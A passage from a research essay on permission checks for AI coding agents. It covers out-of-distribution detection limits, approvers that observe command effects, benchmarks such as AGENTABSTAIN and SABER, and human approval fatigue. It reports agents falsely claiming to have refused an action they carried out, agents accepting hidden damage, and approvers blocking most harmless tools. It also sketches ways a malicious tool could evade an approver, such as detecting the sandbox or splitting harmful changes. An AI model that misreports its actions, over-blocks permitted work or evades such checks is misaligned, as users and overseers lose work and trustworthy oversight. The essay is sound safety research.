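If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can follow any distributions, no training method can reliably find the best detection rule in a collection whose rules flag different inputs. This is because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose one kind of command makes up 20% of familiar commands and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of all commands are unfamiliar, accepting that kind produces fewer errors. If 90% are unfamiliar, flagging it does. The familiar examples are the same in both cases, so no amount of training on them can show which rule is better.

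Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, the collection contains a rule that flags it.
- The collection has a finite VC dimension, which limits how many arbitrary patterns its rules can reproduce.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept as familiar.

Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite. Digital photographs and commands of limited length are finite in number, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. They show that, under a mild condition on the available scores, learning is impossible once the number of possible inputs is large enough relative to the scores' VC dimension.

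The theorems rule out a detector that works for every source of unfamiliar inputs, but a detector may still work well for particular sources. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a familiar example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects examples. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of limited size, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples the detector needs. Detection is also learnable if the two sources don't overlap and the probability density of either one changes smoothly.

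These conditions are hard to check for an action classifier. Like SafeOpt, the τ rule needs a measure of distance that reflects what commands do. If distance is based on spelling, any τ large enough to cover ordinary variations would also accept destructive commands that differ by a single character.

### Results close to the training data and far from it

Benchmarks divide unfamiliar images into near and far. According to *OpenOOD* (2022), near images differ from the training data only in what they show, while far images also differ obviously in style. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images and text. In the table, AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that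 the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 100% | 0% |

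At this threshold, the detector misses about three in five unfamiliar images despite an AUROC of 84%. The far results are much better, but CLIP's training data probably included many digits and textures. Those images are unfamiliar only in that they don't belong to the categories CLIP was asked to recognize.

Which score works best also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for an older ImageNet network. On textures, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 89.8%, slightly ahead of energy at 88.7%. On iNaturalist plant photographs, Mahalanobis had 63.7% and energy had 90.6%. A designer can't choose between the two scores without knowing which kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

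Many developers tune the detector on sample unfamiliar data. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show that this can badly inflate results. They fitted detectors on one unfamiliar dataset and tested them on new images from the same dataset, as researchers usually do. They then repeated the test on a dataset the detectors had not been fitted on.

| Detector | ImageNet: same dataset | ImageNet: new dataset | CIFAR-100: same dataset | CIFAR-100: new dataset |
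|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned score | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear rule fitted to all the network's features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

About three-quarters of the apparent gain in AUROC disappeared on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 the fitted detector did worse than the unfitted one. The fitted rule had mostly learned to recognize one particular dataset. Lee and Kang found no such inflation when they tuned only one constant on the benchmark's standard validation dataset, so a little tuning can be harmless.

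Developers of safety classifiers face the same risk. If they hold back individual attacks for testing, as Apollo Research did with Claude Code's auto mode, a good result may show only that the classifier recognizes more attacks of a kind it was trained on. To test it on unfamiliar harms, they would have to leave a whole kind of harm out of training. For example, they could train a classifier on deletions and leaks, then test it on commands that quietly weaken a security setting.

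### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those and 20% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 2,075 flags, or 4.6%, are correct.

The ImageNet results in the table above are for a stricter threshold, which flags 5% of familiar images. With the same 1% of unfamiliar inputs, the detector would raise 495 false alarms. If all the unfamiliar inputs were like the near images, it would catch 39 of them, and about 7% of its alarms would be correct. If they were all like the textures, it would catch 82, and about 14% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs could flag only about 1% of familiar ones.

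A larger share of alarms are correct when unfamiliar inputs are common, as they may be when a coding agent starts on a new project. If 30% of its commands were unfamiliar, about two-thirds of the alarms from the detector with the 20% false-alarm rate would be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is a poor guide when the two groups differ greatly in size, because it doesn't depend on how common each group is.

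A correct alarm means only that the input is unfamiliar. If one unfamiliar input in 20 is dangerous, about five of the 2,075 alarms in the first example concern an unfamiliar danger. A system that blocked on every alarm would stop over 400 inputs for each of those five. An alarm could still be useful if it triggered a quick check, such as reading a script before running it. The detector would reduce the inputs to check from 10,000 to about 2,000 and miss only five of the 100 unfamiliar ones.

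### Familiar words in an unfamiliar command

An agent often runs commands like `find . -name "*.tmp" -delete`, which deletes temporary files in the current folder. The command `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"` contains the same words, but `find` processes them from left to right, so it deletes everything before checking the file name. A classifier that only counts words, like some that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested, can't distinguish the two commands.

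A generative model would take the order into account, but its likelihood can mislead as it did with the house numbers. The likelihood of a command is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the ones before it. If each word had a probability of 0.1, a three-word command would have a likelihood of one in 1,000, and a nine-word command one in a billion. The three-word `find . -delete`, which also deletes everything, could then look more familiar than a long, harmless command. Dividing by length removes this advantage, but a command made of short, common words would still be rated likely, regardless of what it does.

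Treating every new combination of words as unfamiliar doesn't work either. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁵ five-word sequences, and a log of a million commands covers at most one in a billion of them. Most of the sequences are meaningless, but an agent will keep writing useful ones that aren't in the log. A detector that flags new combinations therefore flags much of the agent's ordinary work, but flagging only new words lets `find . -delete` through.

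A modern language model has probably learned what `-delete` does in either position, so it can recognize that danger without a detector. But general knowledge of commands isn't enough to predict what `./tools/prune.sh --deep` will do, because that depends on the script's contents. In this case, the classifier needs to detect that it hasn't read the script, rather than judge how unusual the command looks.

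### Whether agents notice that something is missing

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice problems like this. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, one task can go ahead, and the other is identical except for one change to the instruction, the tools or the environment that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask a question. In one example, a user wants a briefing on a policy document approved in 2024, but the year is 2024 in the file's own details and 2025 in the official register. Other changes include missing details, contradictory instructions and failing tools.

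An agent gets credit for a pair of tasks only if it acts in the first and abstains in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that guessed at random would score at most 25%. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The newest models tested already have successors, which may do better.

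On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that could go ahead and abstained correctly in 59.1% of the others. If the two skills were unrelated, an average model would get both tasks in a pair right about 48% of the time, close to the actual 45.7%. Within each model, the correlation between acting correctly and abstaining correctly on the same pair averaged −0.10. Gemini 3 Flash was among the best at acting, at 91.7%, but abstained correctly only 43.6% of the time.

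The negative correlation could arise even if skill at tasks is useful for abstaining. If a task looks risky, a model may refuse both versions, which counts as a failure on the one it should complete and a success on the one it should decline. That alone would push the correlation below zero. But the results show that developers can't assume an agent will learn when to stop just because it gets better at finishing tasks. Across successive versions, Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

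Some problems came to light only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent went ahead even though a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped it. Models were also no more careful when a task involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information. In 2.6% of the cases where an agent should have abstained, it carried out the action and then claimed to have refused.

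*AGENTABSTAIN* tests whether an agent notices gaps or conflicts in the case it is working on, and a careful reader would recognize most of these. Unfamiliarity is harder to notice because an unfamiliar input can be complete and consistent. Language models also wrote the tasks and helped score the answers, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed.

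### A test that could settle the question

People who favour blocking can reply that a permission list doesn't need a detector, because it requires evidence of safety and treats everything else as unfamiliar. This is a good answer for servers and folders, but it fails once the system also permits actions that resemble those on the list. The system then has to judge whether a new action is similar enough, which is the same problem a detector has to solve.

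A decisive experiment would apply Lee and Kang's method to agents' commands. Researchers would sort real commands by effect, then leave one harmful kind and one harmless kind out of everything used to build the classifier and the detector and to set the threshold. They would set the detector to flag 1% of familiar commands, measure how many of the left-out commands it flags, and repeat with other kinds left out. They would need to test many kinds, because even if the detector caught 20 out of 20, the 95% upper bound on the share of kinds it misses would be about 14%.

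If the detector flagged 90% of the left-out commands, and 1% of commands in use were unfamiliar, nearly half its alarms would be correct. It would then be practical to block unfamiliar commands or send them to a reviewer. If the detector flagged few of the left-out commands, a system could still block by default, but only with explicit lists or direct evidence about what each command does. The researchers should also run a hazard-flagging rule on the same left-out harms. If the rule caught nearly all of them because their effects were on its list, a detector would add little, and the case for permitting unfamiliar actions would be much stronger.

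## What counts as evidence that an action is safe

A system that blocks by default can do useful work only if it can tell which actions are harmless. A classifier can get evidence about a coding agent's command in four ways. It can compare the command with past safe ones, judge its text, predict its effects, or run it somewhere the changes can be undone and check the results. A good test for all four is to consider two workspaces, one where `make clean && make` deletes only temporary files and one where it deletes the source code. Evidence that is the same in both workspaces can't justify permitting the command in either.

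### Resemblance to past safe actions

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns from recorded runs of an agent. For each tool call, the program tracks where the details came from, such as the user's request, the user's own contacts or an email from a stranger. A classifier trained on harmless and hijacked runs then estimates the probability that a new call is malicious. The program permits the call if the estimate is below 0.33 and blocks it if the estimate is 0.66 or above. For estimates in between, it checks sensitive details, such as account numbers, against those in earlier harmless runs. If that check is inconclusive, a language model compares the call with the user's request.

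In tests on 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents, the program permitted 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. It did worst with the GitHub and shopping agents, whose legitimate work often uses details from untrusted pages. Sequeira and colleagues also tested a rule-based version, which permits a call if no rule applies to it. This version could therefore permit an entirely unfamiliar call, although the program is meant to block whatever falls outside past behaviour.

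This approach suits agents with a fixed set of tools, where an attack usually introduces a detail from the wrong source. It can't distinguish the two build commands, because the user's request and the agent's words are the same in both workspaces.

### The text of the action

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that checked the wording of a command instead of its effect. Different commands can do the same damage, so a filter that blocks `rm` doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file through Python. A command's effect can also depend on the file it runs, so a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains.

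The text of an action is good evidence of whether it is safe when the text determines what the action will do. A request to edit a file contains the new content, and a request to send an email contains the recipient and the message. But a shell command may contain little more than the name of a program.

### Predicted effects

A guardrail can use a language model to predict what an action will lead to. *SafePred* (2026) describes such a guardrail and reports that it detects long-term risks better than guardrails that only react to the current step. The guardrail's failures came from weak reasoning or a poor safety policy. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a wrong prediction can also make an unsafe action look acceptable.

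In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of the predictions matters. They gave agents digital office tasks, blocked actions with bad predicted consequences, and then tampered with the predictions. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, with both scores out of 100.

| What the guardrail used | Safety score | Task completion |
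|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Real predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text in place of the explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The inverted predictions gave the highest safety score because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules. A better safety score therefore does not by itself show that a guardrail has good evidence. Zhao and colleagues also found that predictions were less reliable for steps further ahead. Several models missed many more of the risky steps at that distance, but their overall accuracy hardly changed because most steps were harmless.

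### Running the command before approving it

Wu and colleagues built CAPER, an approver that gets its evidence by running the command. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network connection. When the agent proposes a command, CAPER takes a snapshot of the container and runs the command there. It logs which files the command reads and changes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts. It doesn't show the agent the output yet.

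CAPER then condenses the log into a short report. In one set of tests, the median log was 62.5 KB, most of it routine, and the median report was 0.9 KB. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and any reads of protected files, such as those that store passwords. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. It also gives the number of events omitted.

A separate language model receives the report, the command, the user's task and the conversation, and decides whether the command's effects are within what the user asked for. If it permits the command, CAPER keeps the changed container and releases the output, so the command runs only once. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

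With `make clean && make`, the report would list deleted source code in one workspace and only deleted build files in the other. In one recorded test, an agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, apparently to check which packages a project needs. The report showed that the script had read a password file and then tried to connect to outside servers, and CAPER blocked it.

For changes inside the container, CAPER doesn't have to rely on future runs resembling past ones, because it keeps the changes from the same run it observes. The extra work adds about half a second to a permitted command and a second and a half to a blocked one, on top of about three seconds for the model's decision.

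### Safe twins

To test whether this evidence helps, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called YoloFS-Ext from 13 small projects that Zhong and colleagues had used. In each dangerous task, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a deployment, and names the tool to run. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request, command and files, except that its tool does only what the user asked.

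There are 102 such pairs. The researchers hid the harm in four ways: in a readable script, behind a Makefile that calls a script, at the end of a chain of scripts, and in a compiled program without its source code. To check that an approver with full information could tell the twins apart, they gave two language models the complete code and the resulting file changes. The models judged correctly in all 1,224 attempts.

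The twins expose an approver that is merely strict, because it blocks them too.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | None |
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

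### Strictness without evidence

The twins showed that the approver that had only the conversation blocked more than three in five harmless tools. Without them, it would look good, since it cut harm from 71.6% to 17.6%. When the approver received only the command, its verdict depended mostly on how the command looked. It blocked every harmless twin that ran as `./run.sh` or `./tool`, but hardly any that ran as `make go`.

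The predictions came from a model that could follow a command through up to three levels of files but couldn't read compiled programs. They cut harm to 3.9% but did not reduce the share of twins blocked. The approver understandably blocked every compiled twin, but it also blocked 46% of the plain scripts, even though the predicting model could read those. Wu and colleagues say this is because a prediction leaves the approver uncertain.

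Observing an action's effects was no better than predicting them at preventing harm. Eight dangerous tasks ended in harm with observation and four with prediction, a difference too small to mean much. But with observation, the share of harmless twins blocked fell from 61.8% to 1.0%. This matters most for a default-to-unsafe rule, which can block dangerous actions without evidence and needs it mainly to permit harmless ones.

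Most existing approvers that judge text had the opposite problem on this benchmark and blocked very little. Claude Code's auto mode, whose classifier doesn't receive the contents of a project's own scripts, blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of twins. TS-Guard, a guard model for tool calls, blocked 8.8% of each. CAPER blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the matching ones.

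Suppose 50 of 1,000 unfamiliar scripts are dangerous. An approver with CAPER's rates would block about 42 dangerous scripts and 9 harmless ones, so about four in five of its blocks would be correct. An approver with TS-Guard's rates would block about 4 dangerous scripts and 84 harmless ones, so only 5% of its blocks would be correct, which is no better than choosing scripts at random. Making the approver stricter wouldn't help if it raised the block rates for dangerous and harmless scripts equally.

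The approver did even better when it saw only the command and its observed effects. One dangerous task ended in harm, and it blocked no twins. It hardly needed to know what the user wanted, because in this benchmark the harm always falls on a file unrelated to the request. In ordinary work, an approver may still need the conversation, because deleting the same file can be right in one task and wrong in another.

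### Results on a broader set of harms

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents more broadly, in realistic project workspaces, and judges both the commands they run and the state they leave behind. Some workspaces contain malicious instructions in a project file, some give the agent the option of a risky shortcut, and some contain a warning against what the user has asked for. The workspace matters because a command that is routine in development, such as resetting a database, may be disastrous in a live service.

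Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that need only shell commands. The table leaves out harmless runs that ended with neither a finished task nor a deliberate stop.

| System | Ended in harm | Completed safely | Declined or paused before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 9.1% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 19.1% |
| Claude Code with auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 18.3% |
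| Claude Code with CAPER | 10.0% | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 14.1% |

CAPER's best result, 6.7%, came from a simpler agent program than Claude Code. The fairest comparison with auto mode uses Claude Code with the same agent model and the same approver model, gpt-5.6-luna, in both cases. Switching from auto mode to CAPER then cut harm from 14.8% to 10.0%, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden harm. Observation helps most when the danger is in code that the approver would not otherwise see.

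The benefit also depends on the kind of harm. In Claude Code, CAPER cut the harm rate in tasks about leaked information from 18.5% to 2.2%. In tasks about destroyed data, the harm rate was 18.2% with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode. The difference is only about four tasks, but there is no sign that observation helped, possibly because a report can show that a table has lost its rows but not whether the user wanted them deleted.

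CAPER's caution also lowered the share of SABER tasks completed safely, by nearly nine percentage points compared with no approval. It blocked at least one command in 79% of the tasks. SABER has no safe twins, so we can't tell from these results how many of the blocks were mistakes.

### Who judges the effects, and when

YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, also observes effects, but it shows them to the agent after each command instead of to a separate approver. It stages the agent's changes so that they don't reach the real files until the user accepts them, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Claude Code undid the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects and accepted it as part of the job in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed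 the deletion but considered it normal.

Of the 102 dangerous tasks in YoloFS-Ext, 35.3% ended in harm with YoloFS and 7.8% with CAPER. With YoloFS, three of the 66 tasks in which the agent undid changes ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent has to judge the changes before the system keeps them.

The comparison doesn't quite establish that the judge must be independent, because the judges were also different models. GLM-5.3-Flash ran the agent, and gpt-5.6-luna was CAPER's approver. When CAPER used a weaker approver, 33.3% of dangerous tasks ended in harm despite the observed effects, almost as many as with YoloFS. The judge's capability may therefore matter as much as its independence.

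Their test of YoloFS also stopped before the user's final review, which could still have rejected the staged damage, and left out the permission requests that YoloFS normally makes when a command tries to read files outside the project. On SABER, YoloFS left slightly more harm than no approval at all, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The argument for judging early is strongest for leaks, since restoring a snapshot doesn't take back a password the agent has already sent.

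### How far the results reach

Each system attempted each task only once. The 95% interval for CAPER's harm rate on YoloFS-Ext is 4.0% to 14.7%, and the interval for its false-block rate on the twins is 0.2% to 5.3%. Even 5.3% is far below 61.8%, so the main finding is unlikely to be due to chance.

A program scored YoloFS-Ext by checking the files, but SABER's scoring relies partly on a language model, which can make mistakes. Wu and colleagues also revised SABER's scoring rules after finding that the original rules counted some harmless commands as harmful. Under the original rules, harm was 9.0% with CAPER, 16.0% with auto mode and 22.9% without approval, the same order as under the revised rules.

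The false-block rate would probably be higher than 1.0% in everyday work, because the twins are unusually easy to clear, with tools that change only what the request calls for. The researchers also left out 39 possible tasks in which the damage fell on files that the request itself covered, which would have been harder to judge. A real clean-up script might delete old logs that nobody mentioned, and the approver would have to guess whether the user minded.

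Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence against relying on trial runs. When they replaced the predictions in their office tasks with sandbox results, the safety score was 84.7 instead of 85.1, and task completion fell from 82.4 to 78.3. This score measures whether an agent stays within its permitted tools, files and flows of information, so hidden code probably mattered less than in YoloFS-Ext. A safe step can also lead to an unsafe one later, which a trial of the first step won't reveal.

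Neither benchmark that Wu and colleagues used includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful, but then the run that CAPER keeps would be harmless. An attack would be more likely to succeed if it left behind something that does harm later, or split a harmful change among several innocent-looking commands. An attacker could also plant text in a file, hoping that it reaches the approver through the report. CAPER checks only shell commands, so a harmful edit made to a settings file by other means would pass unless the agent's own software stopped it.

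### Actions that nobody can try first

Restoring a snapshot undoes only changes to the container's files, so it can't reverse an email, a payment or a deletion on another company's server. CAPER cuts off the network for this reason, so it can record what a command tried to send but not what the receiving server would have done with it. A script that needs a reply may also stop early, leaving the rest of its effects unobserved. Wu and colleagues suggest a go-between that records each request and answers with a placeholder.

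Some outside systems can hold a change until it has been checked. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a program that makes a change in a database and compares the result with what the user approved before making the change permanent. The program can't reverse an effect that has already happened elsewhere, but it blocks any later steps that depend on that effect unless there is complete evidence that the outcome matches the approval. *Cordon* (2026) similarly can undo only local changes that pass through its own software. It either blocks other operations or records that the agent has gone beyond what it can undo.

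For an email or a payment, the text of the request can provide much of the evidence that the missing trial would have given, because it contains the recipient and the message or amount. A default-to-unsafe rule would block the request until the user named the recipient or a trusted list included them. A hazard-flagging rule would allow it unless it matched a known danger, such as a password in the message. Before releasing the request, a classifier that abstains would show a reviewer its exact text, which is much more informative than the name of the script that produced it.

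The hardest case is a request whose text gives almost no information about its effects, such as one that tells another company's server to run an unfamiliar job called `refresh`. Nobody on the agent's side can read the job's code or safely observe it running. Abstaining helps only if the reviewer can reach someone who knows what the job does. Otherwise, a rule that treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe blocks the request, and a rule that blocks only recognized hazards allows it. Neither decision is based on evidence about this particular job, so the choice between the rules depends on whether wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing such requests has the greater expected harm.

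## What false blocks and repeated questions cost

Wrongly blocked commands and unnecessary questions both waste time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people approve or refuse each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. They took 142 seconds on average for all 18, or about 8 seconds per action. At that rate, the 720 approvals in OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions would take about an hour and a half, plus any time the agent spent waiting for someone to return.

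Critics of cautious defaults go further and argue that caution defeats itself, because people who get too many prompts switch the checks off, write rules that permit nearly everything, or develop approval fatigue and stop reading. Suppose a strict classifier misses 5% of dangerous actions, but a quarter of its users switch it off. If all users face equal danger, about 29% of dangerous actions get through. A looser classifier that misses 20%, but that only 5% of users switch off, lets through 24%. The strict classifier is safer only if fewer than a fifth of its users switch it off.

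### Switching the checks off

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad.

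Trębacz and colleagues describe the same behaviour at OpenAI. Frustrated users switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits, and a "sizable minority" of staff allowed every command that starts with the word `python`. The researchers don't say how many users switched. They report that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Designers can also make a system less cautious to avoid false alarms, as Uber did when it added a one-second delay before emergency braking.

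In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent's actions were approved automatically. But people rarely report sessions that went well, so we can't tell from these reports how often automatic approval leads to damage.

The figures also don't show that users would have kept the checks on if there had been fewer prompts. Users who want an agent to work overnight may bypass a system that prompts them even once. Others rely on a sandbox instead, as did three of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Tolerance for prompts also varies. In the same researchers' survey, 22.4% of 107 respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each request.

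Nearly all this evidence is about questions rather than blocks. A system that prompts users for every command is abstaining. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block by auto mode, and that the employees quoted were happy to keep using auto mode. Anthropic published the article to promote the product, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may tolerate occasional blocks better than constant questions.

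### Approving without reading

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and later reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is more revealing because it suggests that they push back on some kinds of question. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as a clumsy approach that isn't dangerous.

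A survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, gives more direct evidence. It covered seven kinds of agent action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, and 64% of the 203 developers often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully checked the agent's code (61%) than among those who didn't (67%). It was much higher among those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

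In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 20.6% that they approved by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own care, so the real figures may be worse.

Repeated warnings were already losing people's attention before coding agents existed. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a security warning weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. It also cites evidence that attention recovers after a period without warnings.

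### A test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on code with an agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 that auto mode let through. Having a person like these testers review the commands that the classifier let through would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

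Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the missed commands, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83%. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their everyday work, or never had much reason to read them.

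There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% applies to ordinary users. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in these sessions, and a high block rate means little without that number.

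Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, and people also did badly in an independent study. In an experiment with 303 participants, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% noticed when an attacker had turned their AI agent against them.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the users had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

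This comparison is observational, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends this. That habit alone could put more serious harm in the manual group. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm across all sessions. The difference is consistent with the tester study, but we can't tell from it how much harm auto mode prevented.

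### When a reviewer is worth asking

A reviewer this unreliable changes the earlier three-way cost example, in which a missed harm had a loss of 100, a false block 1 and a question 0.5. Suppose the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous actions and never refuses a harmless one. If *p* is the probability of harm, the expected loss from asking is now

0.5 + 86.4 × *p*.

Permitting still has an expected loss of 100 × *p*, and blocking 1 − *p*. Asking is better than permitting only when *p* is above about 0.037, and better than blocking only when *p* is below about 0.006. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so asking is never the best choice.

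The break-even point for other reviewers is easy to find. Asking has its best chance when the classifier is most torn, which is at *p* = 1/101, where permitting and blocking both have an expected loss of about 0.99. Let *r* be the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches and *f* the share of harmless ones they refuse. At that point, the reviewer removes a share *r* − *f* of the loss, and the question adds 0.5. Asking therefore pays only if

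0.99 × (*r* − *f*) > 0.5, or *r* − *f* > 0.505.

A reviewer who never refuses a harmless action has to catch just over half of the dangerous ones. Two independent experiments measured how often people refuse harmless actions and how often they catch dangerous ones. Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, judged actions such as buying travel insurance that nobody had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests in four versions of an approval screen. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices.

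| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Difference (break-even: 50.5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers: ordinary prompt | 13.6% | Not reported | At most 14 points |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 37 points |
| Hossain and colleagues: exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 47 points |
| Hossain and colleagues: details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55 points |
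| Hossain and colleagues: the same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 62 points |
| Yan: plain description of each action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 54 points |

Better information can evidently take a reviewer past the break-even point. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Stating the consequence as well, for example that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, brought a further gain, but this could be due to chance because only 20 people used each version.

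These reviewers probably did better than they would at work. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were bad, and in Yan's experiment, seven of 18 were, so participants had frequent reminders to pay attention. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session, which is closer to ordinary use.

The break-even point also depends on the loss from each question. If that loss were below about 0.13 instead of 0.5, even the reviewer who catches 13.6% would sometimes be worth asking. But people take longer to answer a question they read properly. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the stated consequence. If doubling the time also doubled the loss per question, from 0.5 to 1, even a perfect reviewer would not be worth asking in this example.

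### Asking less often, and about larger decisions

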